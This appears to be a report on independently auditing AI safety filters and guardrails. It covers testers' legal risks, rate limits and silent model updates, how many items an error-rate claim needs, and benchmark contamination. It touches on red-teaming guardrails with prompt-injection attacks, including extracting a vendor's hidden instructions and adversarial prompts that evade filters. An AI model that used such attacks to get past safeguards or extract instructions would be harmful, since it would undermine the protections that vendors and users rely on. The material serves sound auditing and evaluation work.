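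In the review that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for a new exemption for "trustworthiness" research on generative AI, such as tests for biased or sexually explicit output. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Copyright Office must consult, later noted that it had supported the idea. The Justice Department's computer-crime section also wrote in support of protecting such research.

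Shira Perlmutter, who then headed the Copyright Office, advised against the exemption. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she accepted that the research was important but found that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201. For example, an exemption wouldn't oblige a company to reopen a researcher's account after closing it. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office describing the refusal as a finding about the scope of section 1201, not a judgement on the research.

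The refusal is partly good news for testers. If section 1201 is not what obstructs the research, most of the research probably doesn't violate it. But a court could disagree, and an exemption would have removed that doubt.

The next review is under way. On 28 October 2026 the Copyright Office proposed to renew all but one of the existing exemptions, so the one for security research should survive, and sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. New requests were due by 24 August 2026, so anyone who missed that deadline will probably have to wait for the following review.

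### Trade secrets

A vendor might claim that an audit exposed its trade secrets. US federal law bans acquiring a secret by "improper means", such as theft or bribery, but expressly excludes reverse engineering from that term. A tester who works out from a guardrail's verdicts which words raise a score should therefore be safe, unless she got access dishonestly or promised to keep the results confidential. EU law similarly allows people to learn secrets by testing a product they lawfully hold, unless a valid duty, such as one in a contract, prevents it.

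The amount of data a tester collects can affect whether collecting it is legal. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using software to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be trade-secret theft, even though anyone could look up a single quote. An audit of 4,000 messages would collect far less data.

An auditor who obtains a vendor's hidden instructions could also face a trade-secret claim, especially if she publishes them. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which sells a medical AI system, sued a competitor for allegedly using prompt injection to extract the system's hidden instructions, and its claims included trade-secret theft. An auditor can usually report that an attack worked without publishing what it revealed.

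### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. The act has no defence for research. Access is unauthorised if the person entitled to control it has not consented to that kind of access, so a vendor's terms may matter more than they do in the United States. In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), the High Court cleared two police officers who had used a police database for private purposes, much as Van Buren had. But the House of Lords criticised the court's reasoning two years later.

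The government has promised to change the Computer Misuse Act. On 3 December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities and comply with certain safeguards (Computing, *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*). In February 2026 the opposition proposed an amendment that would have required ministers to review the need for such a defence (debate in TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). By May the reform was part of the government's National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly.

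Jen Ellis, a consultant who advises the British government, told The Record in May that researchers had hoped for a legal safe harbour and that the proposal was "much narrower". CyberUp, which campaigns for reform, wants a public-interest defence. Like the US policy, a defence for people who report "vulnerabilities" would leave it unclear whether tests for bias or harmful content are covered.

EU law requires member states to punish illegal access to computer systems but leaves them room to protect researchers. Belgium has protected researchers since 2023, provided they act without fraudulent intent, do no more than necessary and promptly report what they find to the national cybersecurity centre. They also need the centre's agreement to publish a vulnerability. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to protect researchers who report flaws at once and seek no gain beyond their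 ordinary pay.

Both laws suit someone who finds a security flaw in a hospital's website better than someone who measures a filter's error rates. An error rate may not count as a vulnerability, and if it does, Belgium's centre could delay its publication.

Germany still had no comparable protection in August 2026, when *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper for the German Informatics Society (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), called for changes to the law. It lists the criminal code, trade-secret law and copyright law among the rules that affect people who look for flaws.

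### Images that testers cannot lawfully hold

A tester needs a collection of harmful items to measure how many a filter misses. If the items are images of child sexual abuse, possessing them is a crime.

US federal law has no research exception for possessing child sexual abuse material. Possession carries up to ten years in prison for a first offence, or more in some cases. A narrow defence covers someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but a useful test would need hundreds.

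English law allows a defence of "legitimate reason" for possessing such an image, but the defence is narrow. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), a university lecturer argued that he had downloaded images for research. The High Court advised courts to be sceptical of such claims and held that the defence does not cover making an image, which includes deliberately downloading one.

Testers in Britain can't avoid the law by using AI to make the test images, because creating or possessing AI-made images of child sexual abuse is also illegal there, as the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet confirms. US law is less settled. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-made images, ruling that the Constitution protects private possession at home, but let charges of producing and distributing them proceed. A university could hardly rely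 on a right that applies to private homes. Gullon-Scott (2026) discusses the difference between US and British law in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*.

An outsider can still measure false positives by testing the filter on lawful photographs. These errors can harm innocent people. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google had closed a father's account after wrongly flagging photographs he had taken of his son's infection for a doctor. But a false positive rate is of little use without the false negative rate.

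The gap is widest for filters that have to recognise new images. Many older tools compare a file with digital fingerprints of known images, and a tester can check the matching with harmless files. A scan that British border officers use cannot detect anything missing from the police database, according to the UK government factsheet. An AI model can produce images that are in no database, so a guardrail has to judge what an image shows.

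Demand for such classifiers is likely to grow. On 16 November 2026 the British regulator Ofcom finalised rules that will require large platforms to screen publicly shared content for abuse images that nobody has fingerprinted. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that the rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Platforms may then have to buy classifiers whose miss rates ordinary outside auditors cannot lawfully check.

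### Britain's authorised testers

In November 2025 Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote that the law blocked companies from testing whether an AI system could produce child abuse images, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they did. He said developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed (Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

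Parliament responded with section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026. It lets the government create defences for people whom a minister authorises to test technology. Section 112 lists the offences these defences can cover, including making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography and sharing intimate images without consent.

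Section 111 protects no one until ministers make regulations and Parliament approves them, as Hanson told the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The regulations can attach conditions and fees to an authorisation and make it an offence for testers to break the conditions.

Few auditors are likely to qualify. The UK's AI Security Institute expects the government to authorise "a small number of organisations", such as AI developers and charities (*Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). The institute and the Home Office plan to consult experts on safeguards to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing. The government has named the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, as a possible tester (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*).

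The wording of section 111 also fits image generators better than filters. It covers tests of whether a technology was made to create prohibited material or could help to create it. An authorised tester could probably examine a model with its filter attached, because the test would show whether the two together can output prohibited images. Running a separate filter on existing images to count how many it misses seems to fall outside the definition. Yet AISI lists reliably detecting such images in a model's output as an unsolved technical problem.

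Ofcom may have a better route. Section 214 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* created a defence for Ofcom's staff and for anyone it engages or who assists it in its online safety work. Ofcom might be able to engage a laboratory to test classifiers as part of that work and publish only the error rates, which could count as an independent audit. The laboratory would have to run the filter on its own machines, because sending the images to the vendor's servers would distribute them.

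Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, has argued that the US Congress should protect good-faith tests of whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse material. A 2025 Senate bill, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would encourage developers to screen their training data for abuse images, but it would do little for an auditor who wanted to measure how often a filter misses them. The most realistic option for now may be for a body that already holds these images lawfully, such as a police force, to run the test itself.

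### Terrorist material and personal data

In Britain, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist, such as a bomb-making manual, is an offence punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Since 2019 the law has expressly recognised academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses. A university that tests a filter on such documents can rely on that wording, but a commercial testing firm would have to persuade a court that its excuse was reasonable. Passing the documents on can be a separate offence. In the United States, the First Amendment generally protects possession of extremist material, although helping a terrorist group is a crime.

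Filters for personal data are easier to test lawfully, because a tester can invent the names and card numbers. But invented data may be tidier than real messages, which would make a filter look better than it is. If the bank supplied real messages, European data-protection law would require a legal basis for using them and for sharing them with the tester and the filter's vendor. The law relaxes some rules for research, but it still requires a legal basis.

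British law already has a defence for one kind of test. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to re-identify people from data stripped of identifying details without the consent of the organisation responsible for the data. Section 172 protects people who do so to test how well the details were hidden, if they reasonably believe the test is in the public interest, intend no harm, and notify the regulator or the organisation, within 72 hours if feasible. An auditor could use this defence when checking whether a filter's masking works. The defence doesn't require a minister's permission, and it covers measuring how well a safeguard works as well as finding security holes.

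The table rates the exposure of an honest tester who has taken no special precautions.

| Test activity | Law | Likely exposure | Available defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending test messages from her own account, against the vendor's terms | CFAA; Computer Misuse Act | Low in the US, less certain in Britain | *Van Buren* and the Justice Department policy in the US; no research defence in the 1990 act |
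| Continuing after the vendor has closed the account | CFAA; Computer Misuse Act | High | Written permission from the vendor |
| Obtaining a real customer's details through a successful attack | CFAA; Computer Misuse Act; data-protection law | Moderate to high | Possibly the Justice Department policy; invented customers avoid the problem |
| Breaking the encryption on a filter's software | Section 1201 | High without an exemption | Security-research exemption, on a lawfully acquired device or with the owner's or operator's permission |
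| Inferring how a filter works from its verdicts | Trade-secret law | Low for thousands of messages, higher for millions | Reverse engineering is lawful if the access was honest and no contract forbids it |
| Holding child abuse images | US and UK criminal law | Very high | None for research in the US; in Britain, work for Ofcom, or authorisation once regulations allow it |
| Holding terrorist manuals | UK Terrorism Act 2000 | Low for universities, moderate for firms | Academic research, journalism or another reasonable excuse |
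| Using real personal data | EU and UK data-protection law | Moderate | A legal basis for the use; invented data avoids the problem |
| Re-identifying people in masked data | UK Data Protection Act 2018 | Moderate | Section 172, with prompt notice |

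## How do API limits, prices and silent updates restrict testing?

A tester with the vendor's permission and a lawful test set still has to send every item through the API, the interface through which software submits messages and receives verdicts. Vendors limit how fast customers can send messages and usually charge for them. These limits and prices currently don't prevent a simple test at AWS and Microsoft, where 30,000 short messages take ten minutes or less and cost under $12. Limits and prices still restrict audits that send many variations of each message. Silent updates are a harder problem, because a tester can't pay to bring back a filter that the vendor has changed or withdrawn.

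### Speed and price

Hartmann and colleagues recorded the rate limits and prices of the five services they audited in 2024. OpenAI's service accepted 25 queries a second, while Perspective API, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw offers for filtering abusive comments, accepted one. Both were free. Microsoft charged $0.40 per 1,000 calls, and Amazon and Google charged by the length of the text.

Newer filters from AWS and Microsoft are faster and somewhat cheaper. In 2025, AWS doubled its limit to 50 calls a second (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits*). In 2024, it cut the price of content filtering to $0.15 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*), and Tech Jack Solutions' *What Is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* still listed that price in May 2026. Microsoft's *Lab 3.4 Content Safety with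 Azure AI Foundry before production* gives a limit of 1,000 requests per ten seconds for paying customers of Content Safety. Turbo360's guide to Azure costs lists the price as $0.38 per 1,000 text records, about half of what Microsoft charged at the launch in 2023.

The table assumes texts of 300 characters, about the length of a short paragraph.

| Service | Queries a second | Time for a million | Cost of a million |
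|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, 2024 | 1 | 11.6 days | Free |
| Azure Content Moderator (paid), 2024 | 10 | 28 hours | $400 |
| Google Natural Language, 2024 | 10 | 28 hours | $1,500 |
| Amazon Comprehend, 2024 | 20 | 14 hours | $300 |
| OpenAI moderation, 2024 | 25 | 11 hours | Free |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, newer | 50 | 5.6 hours | $150 |
| Azure Content Safety (paid), newer | 100 | 2.8 hours | $380 |

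Longer texts are slower and more expensive to test. AWS also caps content filtering at 200 text units a second, so a tester who hides instructions in documents of 20,000 characters can send only ten documents a second. Sending a million would take 28 hours and cost $3,000. Prices also vary by location. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* for its separate European cloud lists about €0.26 per 1,000 text units.

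A tester without a budget faces much tighter limits. Microsoft gives free users 5,000 text records a month, so 30,000 messages would take six months.

Audits cost the most when they try to explain a filter's errors. To find out which words raised a score, Hartmann and colleagues hid different combinations of words in each text and sent every version. This took more than a million queries, even though they analysed only the misclassified texts in two of their four datasets. They report that the cost of queries limited their sample.

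For a simple test, labeling the items probably costs more than the queries. Someone has to decide whether each item is harmful, and at 20 seconds an item, 30,000 items take one person 167 hours.

### How many items a claim needs

Suppose a vendor advertises a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one harmless message in 10,000. If the university team from the earlier example sends its 2,000 harmless messages and the filter flags none of them, that doesn't confirm the advertised rate. A filter with ten times that rate would also flag none of them about 14% of the time.

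If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 2,000 messages the bound is 0.15%, fifteen times the advertised rate. To get it down to 0.01%, the team needs about 30,000 harmless messages without a single false alarm.

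A few errors increase the number considerably:

| False alarms found | 95% upper bound on the rate | Messages needed to support 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ *n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *n* | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ *n* | 78,000 |

The team has to choose the number of messages in advance. If it adds more each time it finds an error until the bound looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

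A vendor whose claim is true can easily fail this test. A filter with a true error rate of exactly 0.01% makes three errors in 30,000 messages on average and has only a 5% chance of making none. A filter that is ten times better has a 74% chance of making none. Seven or more errors would be good evidence against the advertised figure, since a filter that met it would do that badly less than 5% of the time. One to six errors would neither confirm nor refute the figure.

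When errors are more common, testers normally report a confidence interval around the measured rate. A standard formula for a 95% interval is

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ *n*).

If the filter misses 100 of the team's 2,000 attacks, the measured false negative rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 6%. If many teams drew their own samples and calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many attacks. The formula for the interval is unreliable when errors are very rare. For one false alarm in 2,000 messages, it gives a lower limit below zero, whereas an exact calculation gives an interval from 0.001% to 0.28%.

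Small groups within a large test set need their own confidence intervals. ToxiGen, one of the datasets Hartmann and colleagues used, had 202 texts about women, of which 101 were harmless. If a filter wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless texts, the interval would run from 4% to 16%. Another dataset, Civil Comments, had 3,085 harmless comments about women, which would narrow the interval to between 9% and 11%. Comparing two groups adds more uncertainty. If each had 101 harmless texts and an error rate near 10%, chance alone could easily produce a gap of eight percentage points.

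These calculations assume that the test items are drawn independently from the traffic the claim describes. A test set of 300 sentences with 100 small variations each has 30,000 items, but it may reveal little more than the original 300 would. A test on news-site comments, however large, cannot establish how often a filter blocks a bank's customers.

### Results that go out of date

An error rate describes a filter at the time it was tested, and Jigsaw's Perspective is the best-documented case of a filter that changed without its users knowing. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 241 papers that used or studied the service, reports that Jigsaw retrained the model without giving version numbers or keeping a public log of changes. It also describes a 2023 experiment in which other researchers resubmitted a well-known collection of text prompts.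 About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, while 232 newly counted as toxic, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. New scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a widely used benchmark, although the models had not changed.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from Jigsaw's published documentation. A tester who put an insult at the end of a long comment might have concluded that Perspective couldn't detect the insult, when it had never processed that part of the comment.

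Perspective's faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw published much more about it than most vendors do about their filters. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* points out that this visibility is not evidence that Perspective was worse than closed competitors.

Vendors can change their product range as well as the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) announced a Standard tier with enhanced versions of both features, and the price list for the European cloud now lists another tier as "classic". A test result for "Amazon's content filter" is therefore ambiguous unless it includes the tier.

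OpenAI's moderation service can be ambiguous in the same way. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* criticises OpenAI for offering it as "omni-moderation-latest", a name whose underlying model may change. OpenAI's developer documentation also lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, so testers should request that version where possible and record its name.

Testers can detect some silent updates by sending the same few hundred control messages at the start and end of a test and comparing the results. Hartmann and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale in 2024, when they repeated two of their three experiments after about three months and got consistent results. If the control results differ, the tester knows that something changed but usually not what, and can't get the old version back. Even if she publishes everything AWS's benchmark clause requires, readers may be unable to repeat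 the test, because only AWS can restore the model she used.

Open-weight filters avoid this problem, but many take their definition of harmful content from a written prompt, so the tester has to save the prompt as well as the model.

### Getting access and losing it

Some vendors decide case by case who gets an account. Researchers had to apply to use Perspective, and Jigsaw's criteria for accepting them were unclear. A vendor that sells only through a sales team has at least as much control, because it can ask what the account is for and turn away anyone who plans to publish a comparison.

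A vendor may suspend the tester's account before the test is finished, since terms such as Gray Swan's allow suspension over an apparent attack. Sending the attacks slowly might attract less attention, but it gives the vendor more time to update the filter during the test. A test spread over six months of Microsoft's free allowance could easily cover several versions of the filter. Using several accounts would be quicker but may break a contract's ban on getting around API limits.

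A vendor can also close the service to everyone. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. It stopped taking requests for access or higher limits in February, ten months before the closure, so outsiders without an account can no longer get access to test the filter. A team limited to one query a second could score at most 2.7 million texts in December.

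Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which would take 68 days to collect at one query a second. The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, because some of the original datasets restrict copying. Readers have to find the texts themselves, and some may have disappeared. Researchers can use the archive to compare a new filter with Perspective on those texts, but not to score a new text or test whether changing one word changes the score. The team has asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's models.

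### Verdicts without scores

A tester who gets only verdicts has to resend the whole test set for each setting, which multiplies the time and cost. The tester needs only one run if the product returns numerical scores.

AWS made scores easier to get in June 2026, when it introduced an interface that returns them on a scale from 0 to 1. Its older interface applies a customer's policy instead, according to Classmethod's comparison of the two. The new interface covers harmful content, prompt attacks and sensitive information, but not banned topics or blocked words. Testers who use it should also send a sample through the older interface to check that the scores match what customers' filters block.

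A filter's score is not necessarily the probability that a text is harmful. Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores as if half of all texts were toxic, which is far from true of most websites. A score of 0.7 may also mean quite different things in different filters, so testers should compare products by their error rates.

### Auditing with fewer queries

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, present a method for measuring bias with far fewer queries. It estimates the gap between two groups in AUC, the measure that covers all thresholds at once:

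gap = AUC(group 1) − AUC(group 2).

The auditor starts with a large pool of texts and already knows which are harmful and which group each concerns. She sends the filter a handful of them and records the scores. She then trains two small language models on her own computer to reproduce those scores to within 0.01. One is also trained to make the gap between the groups as large as possible, and the other to make it as small as possible. If the method works well, the filter's true gap lies between the two models' gaps.

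Next, she sends the filter the 16 texts on which her two models disagree most, since those scores should narrow the range fastest. She retrains both models with the new scores and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough, then uses its midpoint as her estimate.

The researchers ran the method 20 times on each of two systems. The first was a hate-speech filter that they had deliberately biased, with a true gap of 0.14. The second was GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, which they asked to guess people's occupations from short biographies. They compared the method with ordinary stratified sampling, which picks texts at random but keeps the groups in proportion.

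| System | Average error allowed | Queries with the new method | Queries with stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hate-speech filter | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Biased hate-speech filter | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, 41 times fewer queries, is an imprecise estimate. The 95% interval for stratified sampling for that result runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries, and at the lower end the saving would be about ninefold. With GPT-4.1-mini, the saving was fivefold for the stricter target and small for the looser one.

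The range between the two models also doesn't reliably contain the true gap. It did so at least 95% of the time for the hate-speech filter, but only 33% to 37% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini. When the true gap fell outside the range, it was by only about 0.01 on average. Still, an auditor wouldn't know whether a commercial filter was more like the hate-speech filter or GPT-4.1-mini, so she shouldn't present the range as a 95% confidence interval.

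At current prices the method saves hardly any money on an audit of short texts. The 5,800 queries it avoids in the best case would cost about $2 at Microsoft's price. The method also needs about 40 seconds of computing on a powerful graphics processor for each query it sends, or an hour and a half for 144. Without it, an auditor could send all 5,956 queries to Amazon's filter in two minutes. Even at Perspective's limit of one query a second, sending them all would take about as long as the computing.

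Sending fewer queries helps auditors who rely on a free allowance, fear that heavy traffic will get their account suspended, or want to check dozens of groups and languages after every update. The method does not reduce labelling, because it needs labels for the whole pool, which was about 50,000 texts in each experiment. It also needs numerical scores, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a commercial filter. The experiments do not show that it could shorten the 30,000-message test of a 0.01% false positive rate, which is a different kind of measurement.

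### Judging verdicts without reading the messages

Larger or better samples don't help when nobody may read the traffic. CorrectGuard, a method from Faulkner and colleagues, is meant for such traffic. It trains a second model on public datasets, where the right answers are known, and then uses that model to judge the filter's verdicts on private messages.

To imitate a move to unfamiliar traffic, the researchers tested the second model on each of their 13 datasets after preparing it on the other 12. They did this for three open-weight filters. The most accurate version used GPT-5.4, a large OpenAI model, with instructions and ten labelled examples. The weakest filter's verdicts were right 58% of the time, and GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether they were right or wrong 84% of the time. The other two filters were right 68% and 69% of the time, and GPT-5.4 judged their verdicts correctly 79% and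 83% of the time, respectively.

These gains would not let a bank calculate its filter's error rate. The researchers trained smaller models to estimate the probability that each verdict was correct, but even the best model's estimates differed from actual accuracy by an average of about 21 percentage points. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend CorrectGuard for ranking verdicts, not for estimating overall accuracy. By keeping only the verdicts most likely to be correct, they could accept between 24% and 36% of each filter's decisions, with at most 10% of those wrong. A bank could send the rest to a stronger filter. But a 10% error rate is a thousand times the 0.01% that the vendor claims, although the two rates have different denominators.

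"Without reading" here means that no human reads the messages. In the main version, GPT-5.4 still processes the full text of every message, which a bank's privacy promises might also forbid. The researchers tried a stricter version that removes personal details and turns each message into a string of 3,072 bits with random noise added. This version was much weaker, and for two of the three filters it could accept less than 2% of decisions at the same 10% error limit.

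CorrectGuard doesn't reduce the number of queries either. The researchers built a separate version for each filter by running about 46,500 public test items through that filter and recording its errors. An update to a commercial filter could change its pattern of errors and make the old judgements unreliable without the tester knowing. Correcting this might require running all the items again.

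## What do vendors disclose about training data and accuracy?

Vendors explain in detail how to use their filters but publish little about their training data or error rates. Without that information, an auditor can't tell whether a high score reflects a good filter or one trained on the test data. Laws on training-data disclosure mostly don't cover filters, because legislators wrote them for generative or general-purpose models. Advertising law applies only after a vendor has made a claim it can't support.

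### How a filter can have seen the test

Good collections of attack prompts are scarce, so vendors and auditors often download the same ones. Suppose a vendor trains its filter on a public collection, and the university team from the earlier example later draws its 2,000 test attacks partly from that collection. The filter then scores well partly because it has memorised some of the answers. If it has memorised a share *c* of the attacks and catches a share *r* of the rest, then

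measured catch rate = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*.

A filter that has memorised 600 of the 2,000 test attacks and catches 80% of the others would score 86%. It would rank above a filter that has memorised none of them and catches 84%.

A classifier's training data can accidentally include almost all of a public benchmark. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose developers checked six public benchmarks against their own training data. They found 899 of the 900 items in PL-Guard and 765 of the 900 items in its adversarial version, because an earlier round of data collection had included the test files. PL-Guard had seemed like the ideal external test, and only someone with access to the training data could have discovered the overlap.

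An auditor who sends a private test set to a hosted filter also gives the vendor a copy. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) describes how test items can contaminate training data that developers collect from the web or from calls to a closed API.

A filter may score higher on a test if it was trained on other items from the same dataset, even if it never saw the test items. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compiled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained attack detectors on the internal activity of four open language models. When the detectors were trained on one part of each dataset and tested on another, their AUC was at least 0.996, where 1 is perfect. Fomin then left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the detectors on it, and AUC fell to between 0.83 and 0.92.

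One likely reason for the gap is that eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. A detector can do well by learning, for example, that anything resembling an email from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, is harmless. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Removing 14 of these shortcuts barely changed the score, so Fomin doesn't claim to have proved that they cause the gap.

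Fomin works at the security startup Zenity and mainly tested home-made detectors. An auditor can't repeat the experiment on a commercial filter, because it requires retraining the filter with a dataset left out. The vendor could do this and publish the result.

### Familiar and newly written prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The top scorer, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The smallest drop was 6.5 points.

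These figures overstate the drop for some filters. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a lenient filter scores higher on the public set just by letting prompts through. The last two columns below, calculated from Young's totals, correct for this. Their ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Filter | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
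|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | about 33% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

The drop remains very large for the three best filters. It disappears for LlamaGuard-3-8B, which caught few attacks of either kind.

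Contamination is only one possible explanation. Young's new prompts would be harder even for a filter that had never seen either set, because they hide their purpose, while the public ones are often blunt, such as a request for malware. In one new prompt, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into the supplier database. Young also wrote prompts that seemed likely to succeed, and accepts that the results can't prove contamination.

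Researchers disagree about which test prompts guardrails may have seen in training. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from Protect AI had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data (F1 combines the catch rate with the share of alarms that are right). The detector scored much lower on 200 prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark, which *GuardNet* treats as unseen by every filter in the comparison. Young counts the same 200 prompts as public and therefore possibly memorised, and the vendors' training records would settle the question.

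Young left out commercial services such as OpenAI's because their terms restrict adversarial testing. The best evidence on contamination therefore concerns filters that anyone can download, and whether hosted filters have the same problem is largely a guess. Tests of hosted filters can certainly be contaminated. For example, *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, compared filters from vendors including AWS, Microsoft, Google and Lakera using prompts from Hugging Face, a public website where developers also look for training data.

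### Testing without the training data

A developer can check for contamination by searching the training data for long runs of words from the test set. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) did this for an AI-agent filter and found no shared run of ten or more words. But rephrased questions often got past such searches in earlier work cited in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026). *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model research, reports that training on approximate copies can raise scores almost as much as training on exact ones.

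An auditor without access to the training data has to make it unlikely that the filter has memorised the test items. The most reliable way is to write new items and keep them private until the test. They lose much of their value once she sends them to the vendor, but she can limit the loss by splitting them at random and sending only half. A year later she sends both halves. If the filter has improved much more on the half she sent first, the vendor has probably trained on that half, because a random split makes the two halves about equally hard.

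An auditor can collect attacks that people first posted after the filter's release. This works for a filter with a fixed, dated version, such as OpenAI's omni-moderation-2024-09-26, but "after release" has no clear meaning for a filter that AWS updates automatically.

A cheaper option is to reword public test items without changing their meaning. If the filter catches the original but misses the reworded version, it may have memorised the original, or the reworded version may be harder. If it catches both, it may still have learned from the original, because training on an approximate copy of an item also helps a filter catch it.

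A second filter can help to separate difficulty from memory. Suppose a commercial filter catches 95% of 500 public attacks and 80% of 500 new ones. An open filter, whose published training data excludes the public set, catches 90% and 82%. The extra drop for the commercial filter is

(95 − 80) − (90 − 82) = 7 percentage points.

Memorization could explain those 7 points. But with 500 attacks of each kind, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, and the calculation assumes the new attacks are harder by the same amount for both filters.

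*Toward a theory of Evaluability* also mentions running a model on a hidden test set with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. The vendor could run its filter on the test items without reading them, but it would have to agree to set this up.

None of these methods can clear a filter permanently. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark that is clean now may be included in a later web crawl. A vendor can also retrain the filter the day after the audit.

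### Disagreement about what counts as harmful

A filter can fail a test because the auditor was looking for content the filter wasn't built to detect. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the *POLY-GUARD* test from more than 150 policy documents in fields such as finance, law and education. They had AI models write examples that broke each rule and similar examples that did not, then tested 19 filters on them.

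On the finance examples, which cover matters such as fraud and insider trading, IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) caught 86% of violations, Amazon's filter 53%, OpenAI's newer moderation model 9% and Microsoft's Content Safety none. Content Safety's main categories are hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and a polite request for help with insider trading fits none of them. Its result here is therefore very little evidence of how accurately it detects the content it is designed to catch.

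The difference in definitions probably doesn't explain everything, because Content Safety also caught only 13% of violations in social media messages, where its categories overlap much more with the platforms' rules. Some of the researchers worked at Virtue AI, which was selling its own filters, so their choice of settings deserves close scrutiny.

An auditor can reduce this problem by reporting two results. The first would cover only items that fall under the vendor's published definitions and show how well the filter does what the vendor promises. The second would use the buyer's rules and show whether the filter suits the buyer. A bank might reasonably reject a filter that does perfectly on the first and badly on the second.

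### What vendors publish

Microsoft publishes transparency notes for its AI services. The note on Content Safety describes the filter's categories, intended uses and limitations, and advises customers to test it on their own data. This advice is sensible, but it means customers have to produce the most important figures themselves.

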